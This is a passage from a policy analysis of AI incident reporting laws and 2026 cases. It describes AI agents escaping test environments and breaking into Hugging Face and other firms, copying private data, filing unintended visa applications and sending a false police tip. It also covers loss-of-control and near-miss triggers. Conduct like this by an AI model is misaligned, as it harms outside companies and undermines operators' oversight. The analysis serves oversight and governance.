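Arnold and Llerena also object that the clause depends on facts that only an investigation can establish. The OpenAI case supports this objection, because the best evidence of deception came from outside researchers five weeks after the company's first statement. A developer deciding in July whether it had to report would not have had that evidence, and would have had little reason to look for facts that could create a legal duty.

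### The notice to the European AI Office

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. The exact date is not public, but *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. If that is accurate, OpenAI's notice must have arrived on 20 or 21 July, because the company did not know of its connection to Hugging Face before then. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report, since its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

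That is quick, and it is the clearest example so far of a reporting channel for frontier models working as intended. It is less clear whether the law required the notice. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Küsters disagrees in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules.

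The disagreement is largely about Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development activity on models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. One could argue that the test became a real-world one as soon as agents reached Hugging Face's servers. A company could answer that this was an accident rather than a real-world test, since it never chose to try the model on live systems.

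The argument for reporting is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that this model was a product available in Europe, so its provider already had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI says the research model drove the main intrusion, but that GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Still, OpenAI could have argued that a copy running in a laboratory with reduced safeguards was not the product it sold.

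A future breach could easily involve no model on the European market. For example, a developer might be testing a single unreleased model when it breaks into a German software company, and might then delete the model. The developer could claim the exemption for everything up to the break-in and, with less confidence, for the break-in as well. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack fits this description closely, because OpenAI built it for internal research and withdrew it from use afterwards.

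The event must also count as a serious incident. A days-long intrusion into a company's production systems is a natural example of a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Under the Act alone, the closest fit is serious harm to property, but OpenAI has described the private data its models took as limited.

The Commission has not settled these questions. In October, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the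 incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission could pursue the companies for what happened before the break-ins without first deciding whether the break-ins were reportable.

### How the FRONTIER Act would have treated it

The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not require an injury, so the main question would have been whether OpenAI lost control of its models.

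OpenAI very probably lost control of its agents, in any ordinary sense. For more than a week, they acted outside the environment meant to hold them, against systems they had no permission to enter, and OpenAI did not know. A company seeking to avoid a report could argue that it was able to end the runs at any time and began doing so once it noticed. OpenAI left room for this argument by describing the breach as a warning that loss-of-control incidents are possible. Arnold and Llerena also doubt that the breach clearly counts as loss of control. They would keep loss of control as one sufficient ground for reporting but add others, such as unexpected events that reveal advanced cyber capability or a security failure.

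The breach does not clearly fit the bill's other categories. OpenAI has described no theft of model weights, and the deception clause raises the same doubt about catastrophic risk as California's does.

If leaving the test environment is enough to count as loss of control, the duty to report might have begun in late May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents break the rules by reaching the internet, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A report then would have described an event that had harmed nobody and that the responsible team may have regarded as a configuration problem. But it would have been the only report in this case to arrive in time for an official to ask whether the next evaluation was safe to run.

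### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic had a similar case at almost the same time. During cybersecurity tests, some of its Claude models reached the internet and got into the systems of three companies (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Anthropic disclosed this itself and, according to the Commission official, told the Commission first. Nobody has reported injuries, so three of California's four definitions would not apply, and the fourth would again depend on deception and catastrophic risk. In the EU, the research exemption raises the same dispute as in OpenAI's case.

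In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models, including 20 incomplete visa applications filed on a live government website. The applications were much less serious than a break-in. They injured nobody and caused no obvious serious harm. On these facts, no law discussed here clearly required a report. Only the FRONTIER Act's undefined term "loss of control" could plausibly cover them, and if it did, the Under Secretary would receive a great many similar reports.

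On 11 September, independent security researchers reported a separate case in which OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI also had not reported another case that became public, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

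Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That inference seems right, but a narrow reading could also be the correct one. If OpenAI's description of the RubyGems activity is accurate, it is hard to see which of the Act's four kinds of harm occurred. If the researchers' description is accurate, the activity was an attempted attack on infrastructure many software developers depend on, but a failed attempt may still not be a serious incident.

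| Incident | How it came to light | Which authority knew | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI later identified its own models | Law enforcement, from Hugging Face; the AI Office, from OpenAI | California: no, according to the state. EU: disputed |
| Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic disclosed it | The AI Office, from Anthropic | California: probably not. EU: disputed |
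| RubyGems, May | Independent researchers published it in September | The AI Office, without a formal report from OpenAI | California: probably not. EU: unclear |
| German-language website | Press coverage | No report from OpenAI to the AI Office | California: no. EU: probably not |
| Visa applications on a government site | Anthropic disclosed it in October | Not publicly known | California: no. EU: probably not |

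### How much the laws contributed

None of these incidents is known to have led to a report under California's law, which had been in force since January. The two notices to the AI Office are the only ones a developer is known to have sent to an AI regulator. When the Commission received them, it could not yet impose fines under the EU regime, and whether that regime covers these incidents is still disputed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) accurately notes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

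A broader reporting trigger would fix only part of this. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack days before the developer did, and in the RubyGems case, outsiders published an account that OpenAI says it cannot fully confirm. A duty that falls only on developers produces no report until the developer discovers the incident. The record is therefore at least as strong an argument for monitoring internal tests and giving victims and researchers a way to report as it is for new definitions.

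These cases do not establish that voluntary disclosure works, because they do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have disclosed a break-in that no victim had noticed. Both companies published damaging information that no American law required, but OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police. Anthropic's first disclosure came within days of OpenAI's, when reporters and legislators were watching the whole industry.

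They also cannot show how often such incidents happen. The five in the table are only those that a developer, a victim or an outside researcher noticed and chose to publicise, and all of them involve OpenAI or Anthropic. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. The absence of other developers from the table is therefore weak evidence that their models behave any better.

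## Narrow or wide triggers: near misses and the lessons of other industries

In late May 2026, six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had a near miss when its agents reached the internet without doing any known harm. A narrow reporting trigger would cover the breach at most, while a wide one would also cover the near miss. No law in force imposes a general duty to report near misses, although a few clauses can apply before anyone suffers harm.

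### Why near misses are worth reporting

Catastrophes are much rarer than near misses, so an authority that receives reports only of catastrophes learns slowly, and only after serious harm has occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses in healthcare happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, but if the proportions are similar, a trigger that requires harm excludes most of the evidence.

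A large number of near misses is useful only if they have the same causes as disasters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, not just what failed once in an accident. Enough reports would also show which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm, so officials could stop worrying about them.

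A near miss at one company can also be a warning to the others. Matias and Zhang write that after the July breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If OpenAI had reported its observation in May and an authority had passed on the warning, some of those firms might have checked their own tests weeks earlier.

### Why a wide duty can backfire

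The Frontier Model Forum argues that if definitions are broad, officials will overlook the serious reports among the trivial ones. This objection is strongest for near misses because there are so many of them.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar objection to the FRONTIER Act. The post, written by a non-lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. Each escape would then require a federal report within 72 hours. The post also holds that completely securing a networked environment is essentially impossible, so there would be many reports.

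That reading is plausible as long as the bill leaves "loss of control" undefined. But if models escape often, an authority should know. It could learn this from a monthly count of minor escapes, without a separate report on each one.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that frontier developers record 1,000 unusual events a year, and 10 of them are precursors of serious harm. A narrow trigger catches 2 of the precursors and produces 1 false alarm, while a wide trigger catches 9 and produces 200. An official needs 20 hours to review a full report.

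In a third design, the wide trigger requires only a short notice, which takes an hour to read. Officials then request full reports on the 30 events that look most serious, and these include 8 of the 9 precursors.

| Design | Reports received | Precursors examined in full | Share of full reports that matter | Review hours | Review hours per useful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | 3 full reports | 2 | 67% | 60 | 30 |
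| Wide trigger, full reports | 209 full reports | 9 | 4% | 4,180 | 464 |
| Wide trigger, short notices | 209 notices, 30 full reports | 8 | 27% | 809 | 101 |

The narrow trigger wastes the least time, but it misses 8 of the 10 precursors. Handling full reports on everything would take more than two officials working full time all year. Short notices would reveal almost as many precursors for about a fifth of the work.

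This result depends on officials being able to tell from a notice which events are serious. If the notices were so vague that officials had to choose 30 at random, they would find only about 1.3 precursors on average. Each useful report would then take more than 600 hours, which is worse than reading everything in full. A notice therefore has to include a few specific facts, such as which systems the model reached and whether the developer has stopped it.

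The general rule is to require a report when the expected value of what people learn from it exceeds the cost of writing and reading it:

p × V > C

Here p is the probability that the event is a precursor, V is the value of learning about a precursor, and C is the combined cost to the developer and the authority. Suppose a full report takes 40 hours to write, a notice takes 2, and everyone's time costs $150 an hour. A full report then costs $9,000 to write and read. If V is $500,000, a full report is worthwhile whenever p is above 1.8%.

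By that test, full reports on all 209 events would be better than none, since about 4% of the events matter. But they would cost about $1.9 million, compared with $364,000 for the short notices. The extra $1.5 million would find one more precursor, worth $500,000, so the notices are the better choice. The notices are also better than the narrow trigger, because they find six more precursors at an extra cost of about $56,000 each.

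Nobody knows p or V precisely. V also depends on whether anyone acts on the report. If an authority has no staff who understand the reports, V is close to zero and even a narrow duty is hard to justify. But the formula undervalues patterns because it treats each report separately, when the fifth report of the same weakness may be worth more than the first.

### What nine other industries do

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reporting in these fields generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. They think near-miss reporting could be mandatory too, and find a consensus in the literature that authorities should not punish organisations for reporting their own near misses.

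This division reflects two purposes that one system can rarely serve. To hold companies to account, a regulator needs names, evidence and the power to impose penalties. But people who expect a fine are less likely to admit mistakes, which makes it harder for an authority to learn from those mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government pursuing both purposes may need separate systems.

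Car safety regulation shows the risk of vague duties. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, some companies denied that a defect existed or that it concerned safety. One of them later voluntarily recalled its vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. Some state data breach laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

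A wide trigger can be precise. A rule covering "any agent that connects to the internet from a test environment meant to be isolated" would produce many reports, but an engineer could apply it in minutes. A trigger of "materially increased catastrophic risk" produces few reports and leaves companies much more room to argue about whether an incident qualifies.

Other industries also collect reports from more than one source. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but some come through at least ten others, and air traffic staff supply 7% of the total. Frontier AI laws rely almost entirely on the developer to report incidents, although Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.

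Wei and Heim did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, so their study cannot establish that the benefits of AI incident reporting outweigh its burdens. They also focus on harm caused by AI systems and largely leave out attacks on those systems. Their lessons therefore apply more directly when a model breaks into another company's systems than when someone steals a model's weights.

### Aviation's accident reports and its confidential channel

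Aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Operators must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates but has no regulatory power. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can also report mistakes and close calls to the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA runs this system for the FAA. Because NASA doesn't regulate airlines or license pilots, people have less reason to fear it. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them in enforcement. This protection excludes accidents and crimes. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. Since 1975, the system has received more than 2 million reports and uncovered hazards that no other source had revealed.

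Copying the design is not enough to get companies to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

Keeping reports anonymous would be harder still in frontier AI. Removing names works in aviation because thousands of flights may resemble the one in a report. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an account of how a model escaped could easily identify the company. For example, anyone reading about 1,200 agents that shared a message board would know at once that the company was OpenAI.

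AI companies also compete on the things a useful report would describe, including training methods and model capabilities. Wei and Heim point out that the companies have been reluctant to share such information. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Copying the FAA's close cooperation with airlines could also be risky for a new AI authority, because a regulator that depends on a few companies' goodwill may become too lenient with them.

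A confidential channel for individual employees would probably be easier to copy than one for companies. An engineer whose colleagues had dismissed an alarm could report this without first persuading the company's lawyers. But an engineer on a small team would still be easy to identify, so legal protection from retaliation would matter more than removing names.

The US government created a voluntary channel for reporting AI incidents in October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents, according to Hoefer. In it, the agencies invite developers to share information with them about both "control incidents" and near misses.

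A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. By these definitions, what OpenAI saw in May was probably a control incident rather than a near miss. Disputes over whether to report near misses are therefore partly about what counts as an incident.

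### A trigger based on the developer's own claims

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a different trigger, based on the developer's own security claims. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened one of those claims, whether or not it caused harm.

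For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure. If the developer finds the model coaching a user through an attack on an electricity substation, the claim is false and the event is reportable. Staff do not have to predict the damage the attack might do, which they may be unable to judge.

The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model and its logs, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. In Ortega's hypothetical, the developer reports an AI-assisted phishing attack on an electricity grid after six hours, and the agency warns the grid operator. The agency later discovers how the attacker bypassed the model's safeguards and requires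 developers to test for that method.

Ortega bases the proposal on three US fields in which companies or laboratories must already report some events that harmed nobody:

- **Nuclear power.** Operators must report events that could have disabled certain backup systems, even if nobody needed the systems at the time. In 2024, a plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment facility had not been functional for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Deadlines range from 1 to 24 hours.
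- **Life sciences.** Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, for example in a spill, even if it came nowhere near making anyone ill.
- **Aviation.** The NTSB must hear immediately about some malfunctions and emergencies that injure nobody, such as a fire during a flight. After an investigation, the FAA can impose new safety rules on the whole industry.

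The laboratory rule is the closest parallel to a model escaping a sandbox. It also weakens the argument that escapes are too routine to report, since spills are presumably routine too. However, an AI developer may run thousands of agents in a day, while a laboratory tracks far fewer organisms individually. The laboratory rule therefore supports a duty to report escapes, but it may be impractical to report each one separately.

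As Ortega acknowledges, developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, because each claim adds to what they may have to report. An agency could counter this by reviewing every case before release and insisting on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal also does not specify how much evidence would "weaken" a claim.

The wording of the claims would also determine how many reports the agency received. A developer whose model can take over a hardened network cannot claim that the model is incapable of serious attacks, so it would have to rely on its safeguards. If it claimed that nobody could bypass them, every successful jailbreak would be reportable. If it claimed that the model refused at least 90% of harmful requests in a standard test, a single jailbreak would hardly matter, but a fall to 80% would be reportable.

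The proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the research model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. If OpenAI had done so, it would probably have had to claim that its agents could not reach the internet from the test environment. The observation in late May would have disproved that claim, and the company would have had 24 hours to report it.

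### What a safe harbour protects

A safe harbour is a rule that protects those who report promptly and honestly from some of the legal consequences. A regulator may agree not to fine a company for a failure it reports, or the law may prevent anyone from using the report as evidence in court. The broadest version also limits the company's liability to the people it harmed.

Companies have good reason to want such protection. A candid report may explain which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details are just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. The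 survey did not measure whether physicians actually reported more. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms may keep fewer records if they fear litigation, which would make any reports they file less useful.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they get back gradually if they participate in good faith. This gives companies a reason to keep reporting, although a small deposit would have little effect on the richest developers.

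A badly designed safe harbour could protect negligent developers. If a prompt report gave immunity for everything it described, a developer could let a test continue despite an alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June, and still avoid any penalty by reporting any break-in on the day it was discovered. If the immunity also covered private lawsuits, the victim could lose its right to compensation.

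Legislators could avoid much of this by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. A regulator could not use the developer's account against the developer but could still obtain the logs and interview staff. Legislators could also deny protection to companies that concealed an incident or failed to fix a weakness they knew about. Aviation reporting protections similarly exclude accidents and crimes. Reports of near misses are the easiest to protect because near misses leave no victims to compensate.

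The effect of a safe harbour also depends on how the law defines a prompt report. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer. A safe harbour that counted only the days after discovery might treat this report as prompt, even though detection took about two months. Companies with poor monitoring would then get the same protection as companies that find problems quickly, unless the law also required a minimum standard of monitoring.

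US policy has already moved from threatening AI companies toward protecting those that report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A month later, the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This advice does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a company's lawyers might still recommend saying as little as possible.

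### GovAI, the industry and the critics of wide duties

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues for a wide reporting duty. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious events, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of safe harbours. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it.

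GovAI argues that existing regimes do not reliably reveal incidents, since the public learned about the recent ones in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary exchanges such as its members' own sharing agreement. Both want companies to be candid but disagree about whether that requires a legal duty.

The evidence so far favours GovAI's view. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of how companies implemented and used the Forum's agreement were unclear. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI shared its observation in May with the other members, or whether anyone changed a test because of it. The Forum could strengthen its case by publishing the number of near misses its members exchange and a few anonymised examples of what they fixed.

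The critics of wide duties are right that "near miss" alone would be a poor legal trigger. Almost any blocked request could qualify. A workable duty would list specific events, for example:

- an agent enters an outside system without permission
- an intruder reaches the servers that store a model's weights but fails to copy them
- a user gets a working exploit past a model's safeguards before staff close the account.

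Each would require a short notice, while a periodic count would be enough for minor sandbox escapes. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones. If the mandatory part had a specific list, companies could report ambiguous anomalies voluntarily without having to decide whether each one was legally a near miss.

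## Deadlines, report contents and overlap with cybersecurity breach laws

A report about a live cyberattack loses much of its value within hours, but the AI laws give developers between one and 15 days to file. When a deadline starts matters even more than its length. If a 72-hour limit starts when staff see an agent outside its test environment, the report can arrive weeks earlier than if the limit starts when lawyers decide that the event fits a legal definition.

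### What starts each clock

| Law or bill | Ordinary deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
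| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| EU AI Act, for companies outside the Code | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |

The California Legislature did not specify whether a developer discovers an incident when it sees the event or when it realises that the event meets the whole definition. A company could reasonably choose the later date. On that reading, the 15 days in the earlier example would start in October, when investigators linked the March theft of weights to an injury.

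Kodama and Chen note that New York's deadline is a fifth as long. A reasonable belief is enough to start it. The U.S. House bill similarly starts the clock once a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", so a company could miss the deadline because its staff had the facts but misjudged them.

OpenAI's staff linked the company's models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. Counting from then, a federal report would have been due on 23 July, and a California report, if the state considered the breach reportable, on 4 August. But if the monitoring alert on 27 June was enough for a reasonable belief that OpenAI had lost control of a model, the federal report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before agents got into Hugging Face.

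California and the federal bill both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell the police or, in California, another suitable authority. Danger to computer systems alone does not shorten the deadline, so a developer whose model was still copying a bank's records would have the full 72 hours under the federal bill.

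The bill's urgent deadline also has two drafting problems. First, it starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which may be later than the reasonable belief that starts the ordinary 72-hour deadline. Second, the 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the urgent clause, so a company could argue that telling the police replaces its report to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary, who is responsible for AI security, might then be the last to hear about the most dangerous incidents.

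### The Code of Practice's graded deadlines

In the Code, the European Commission set four deadlines for the initial report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

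The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the deadline for reporting a theft of model weights. The difference makes sense because a stolen model or an open route into a power station may soon cause more harm, which officials may be able to prevent if they hear of it early. Establishing whether a chatbot contributed to a death can take longer, and a few days' delay may make less difference.

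The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, set similar deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days, according to Freshfields. They lack the five-day category for cyber breaches that the Code added for general-purpose models.

All four of the Code's reporting deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that knows a hospital has been attacked may therefore have no deadline until it learns that its own model was involved. This is fair to developers, who cannot report a connection they have not found, but it gives them a reason to investigate slowly. The wording is also slightly inconsistent, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to create the duty to report, yet the deadline runs from awareness. A developer that suspects its model on Monday and confirms it on Thursday could argue for either date.

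The Code partly compensates by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a way to report incidents to them. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. A signatory that never compared such a disclosure with its own logs would have trouble defending its search, even if its five-day reporting period had not begun.

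After the initial report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks. The final report has no outer time limit, so a developer that took six months to fix a weakness could send its root cause analysis eight months after the attack, although the earlier updates should include parts of it.

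California has no equivalent. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but does not have to, so the state could be left with an initial report that the developer knows is wrong.

### What an official needs first

An official handling a live attack first needs to know which systems the model has reached, how it got in and whether it has stopped. The official then needs to know which model was involved and whether its safeguards were off, working or bypassed. The official uses these facts to decide whether to warn other companies, ask an internet provider to block traffic or press the developer to shut something down.

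California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The FRONTIER Act would require similar information but let the Under Secretary add to it by regulation. The Code lists nine items, and the initial report must cover seven of them.

| Fact | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU Code, initial report |
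|---|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Not listed | Not listed | Partly: the harm and the victim |
| How the model got in | Not listed | Not listed | Partly: the chain of events |
| Whether the activity has stopped | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, if the developer can give an end date |
| Which model | Only whether internal use was involved | Only whether internal use was involved | Yes |
| State of the safeguards | Not listed | Not listed | No: left to the root cause analysis |
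| When the developer found out | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

A conscientious company would include most of this in the plain statement California requires. A less forthcoming one could write only that an AI agent had entered another firm's systems during a test on 11 July, explain why that qualified, and tick the box for internal use. The state would not know whom to warn, because the report would not name the other firm.

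The Code's main omission is that it does not require the first report to describe the state of the safeguards. The root cause analysis covers failed or circumvented protections, but a developer can leave that analysis out of the first report. In the Hugging Face case, the absence of the usual safeguards was one of the first things an official would have wanted to know, and OpenAI could have stated it in one sentence.

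None of the three lists includes the date on which the developer learned of the incident. The reporting deadline runs from that date, so an official cannot tell from the report whether the company met it. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have separate fields for when the company detected the incident and when it realised that it had to report it. A long gap between the two would give an official reason to ask what happened in between.

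The Commission also published a form for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Unlike the high-risk form, it has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which the law firm act legal says one would expect. The omission is minor, but an official who receives several reports on the same incident needs to know which is current.

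### Cybersecurity laws that cover the same event

Older laws already require reports of many break-ins, and they mostly put the duty on the organisation that suffers one.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Usual position of the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Victim |
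| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, then a final report | Maker of the flawed product |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours for substantial incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | Victim |
| SEC rule (US) | Public companies | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Victim |

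Under NIS2, reporting deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of a significant incident (roughly, one that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others). In a very short early warning, the organisation states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The 72-hour notification adds an assessment of the damage and any available technical traces of the attacker, which defenders elsewhere can search for in their own networks. No AI law discussed here specifically requires such traces.

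The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products sold before then. A manufacturer must report any actively exploited flaw in its product and any severe incident affecting the product's security. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

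The Act defines active exploitation as exploitation by a "malicious actor". A model that breaks into a system while trying to pass a test is not obviously malicious, and its developer may not be either. A manufacturer that learns the intruder was such a model could therefore dispute whether the duty applies. It should still report, because the rules on severe incidents do not require malice and the manufacturer will rarely know the intruder's identity within 24 hours.

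An AI developer normally has no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act when its model finds a flaw in someone else's product, though it may notify the authorities voluntarily. A company whose internal model has discovered a hundred unknown flaws in widely used software would therefore normally not have to report them under the Act, even though it knows more about them than the manufacturers do.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require American infrastructure operators to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The 72-hour deadline will run from when an operator reasonably believes an incident has occurred, much like the clock in the FRONTIER Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule instead requires public disclosure for investors. Merken and Scarcella report that the disclosure must cover the incident's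 nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Companies must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, but the rule sets no fixed number of days for that decision.

Data protection law may require another report. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. These duties also usually fall on the organisation that held the data.

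When a model is stolen, however, the developer is the victim, and cybersecurity law, unlike the state AI laws, may require it to report the theft even if nobody is injured. CISA's 2024 proposed rule under CIRCIA would require large information technology companies to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, which could well include the theft of a frontier model. A listed company would also struggle to argue that the theft of a model worth billions was immaterial to investors and need not be disclosed. In the EU, the detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident, but they would apply only to developers that count as cloud providers.

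### One attack, hour by hour

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code is testing a model internally. The model escapes and exploits an unknown flaw in a Dutch company's remote-access software to enter the network of a Belgian electricity supplier, where it copies files but does not disrupt the power supply. Assume the FRONTIER Act's July text is law and everyone files each report at its deadline.

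| Hour | What happens | Deadline that starts or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model enters the supplier's network | None, because nobody knows |
| 9 | The supplier's staff notice an intruder and judge the incident significant | NIS2 clock starts |
| 26 | The Dutch company confirms that the intruder used a flaw in its software | Cyber Resilience Act clock starts |
| 33 | The supplier sends its early warning | NIS2, 24 hours |
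| 50 | The Dutch company sends its early warning | Cyber Resilience Act, 24 hours |
| 60 | The developer's staff find an agent outside the test environment and stop it | FRONTIER Act clock starts |
| 70 | The developer's logs show that the agent entered the supplier's network | Code of Practice clock starts |
| 81 | The supplier sends its fuller notification | NIS2, 72 hours |
| 98 | The Dutch company sends its fuller notification | Cyber Resilience Act, 72 hours |
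| 110 | The Dutch company releases a patch | 14-day clock for its final report starts |
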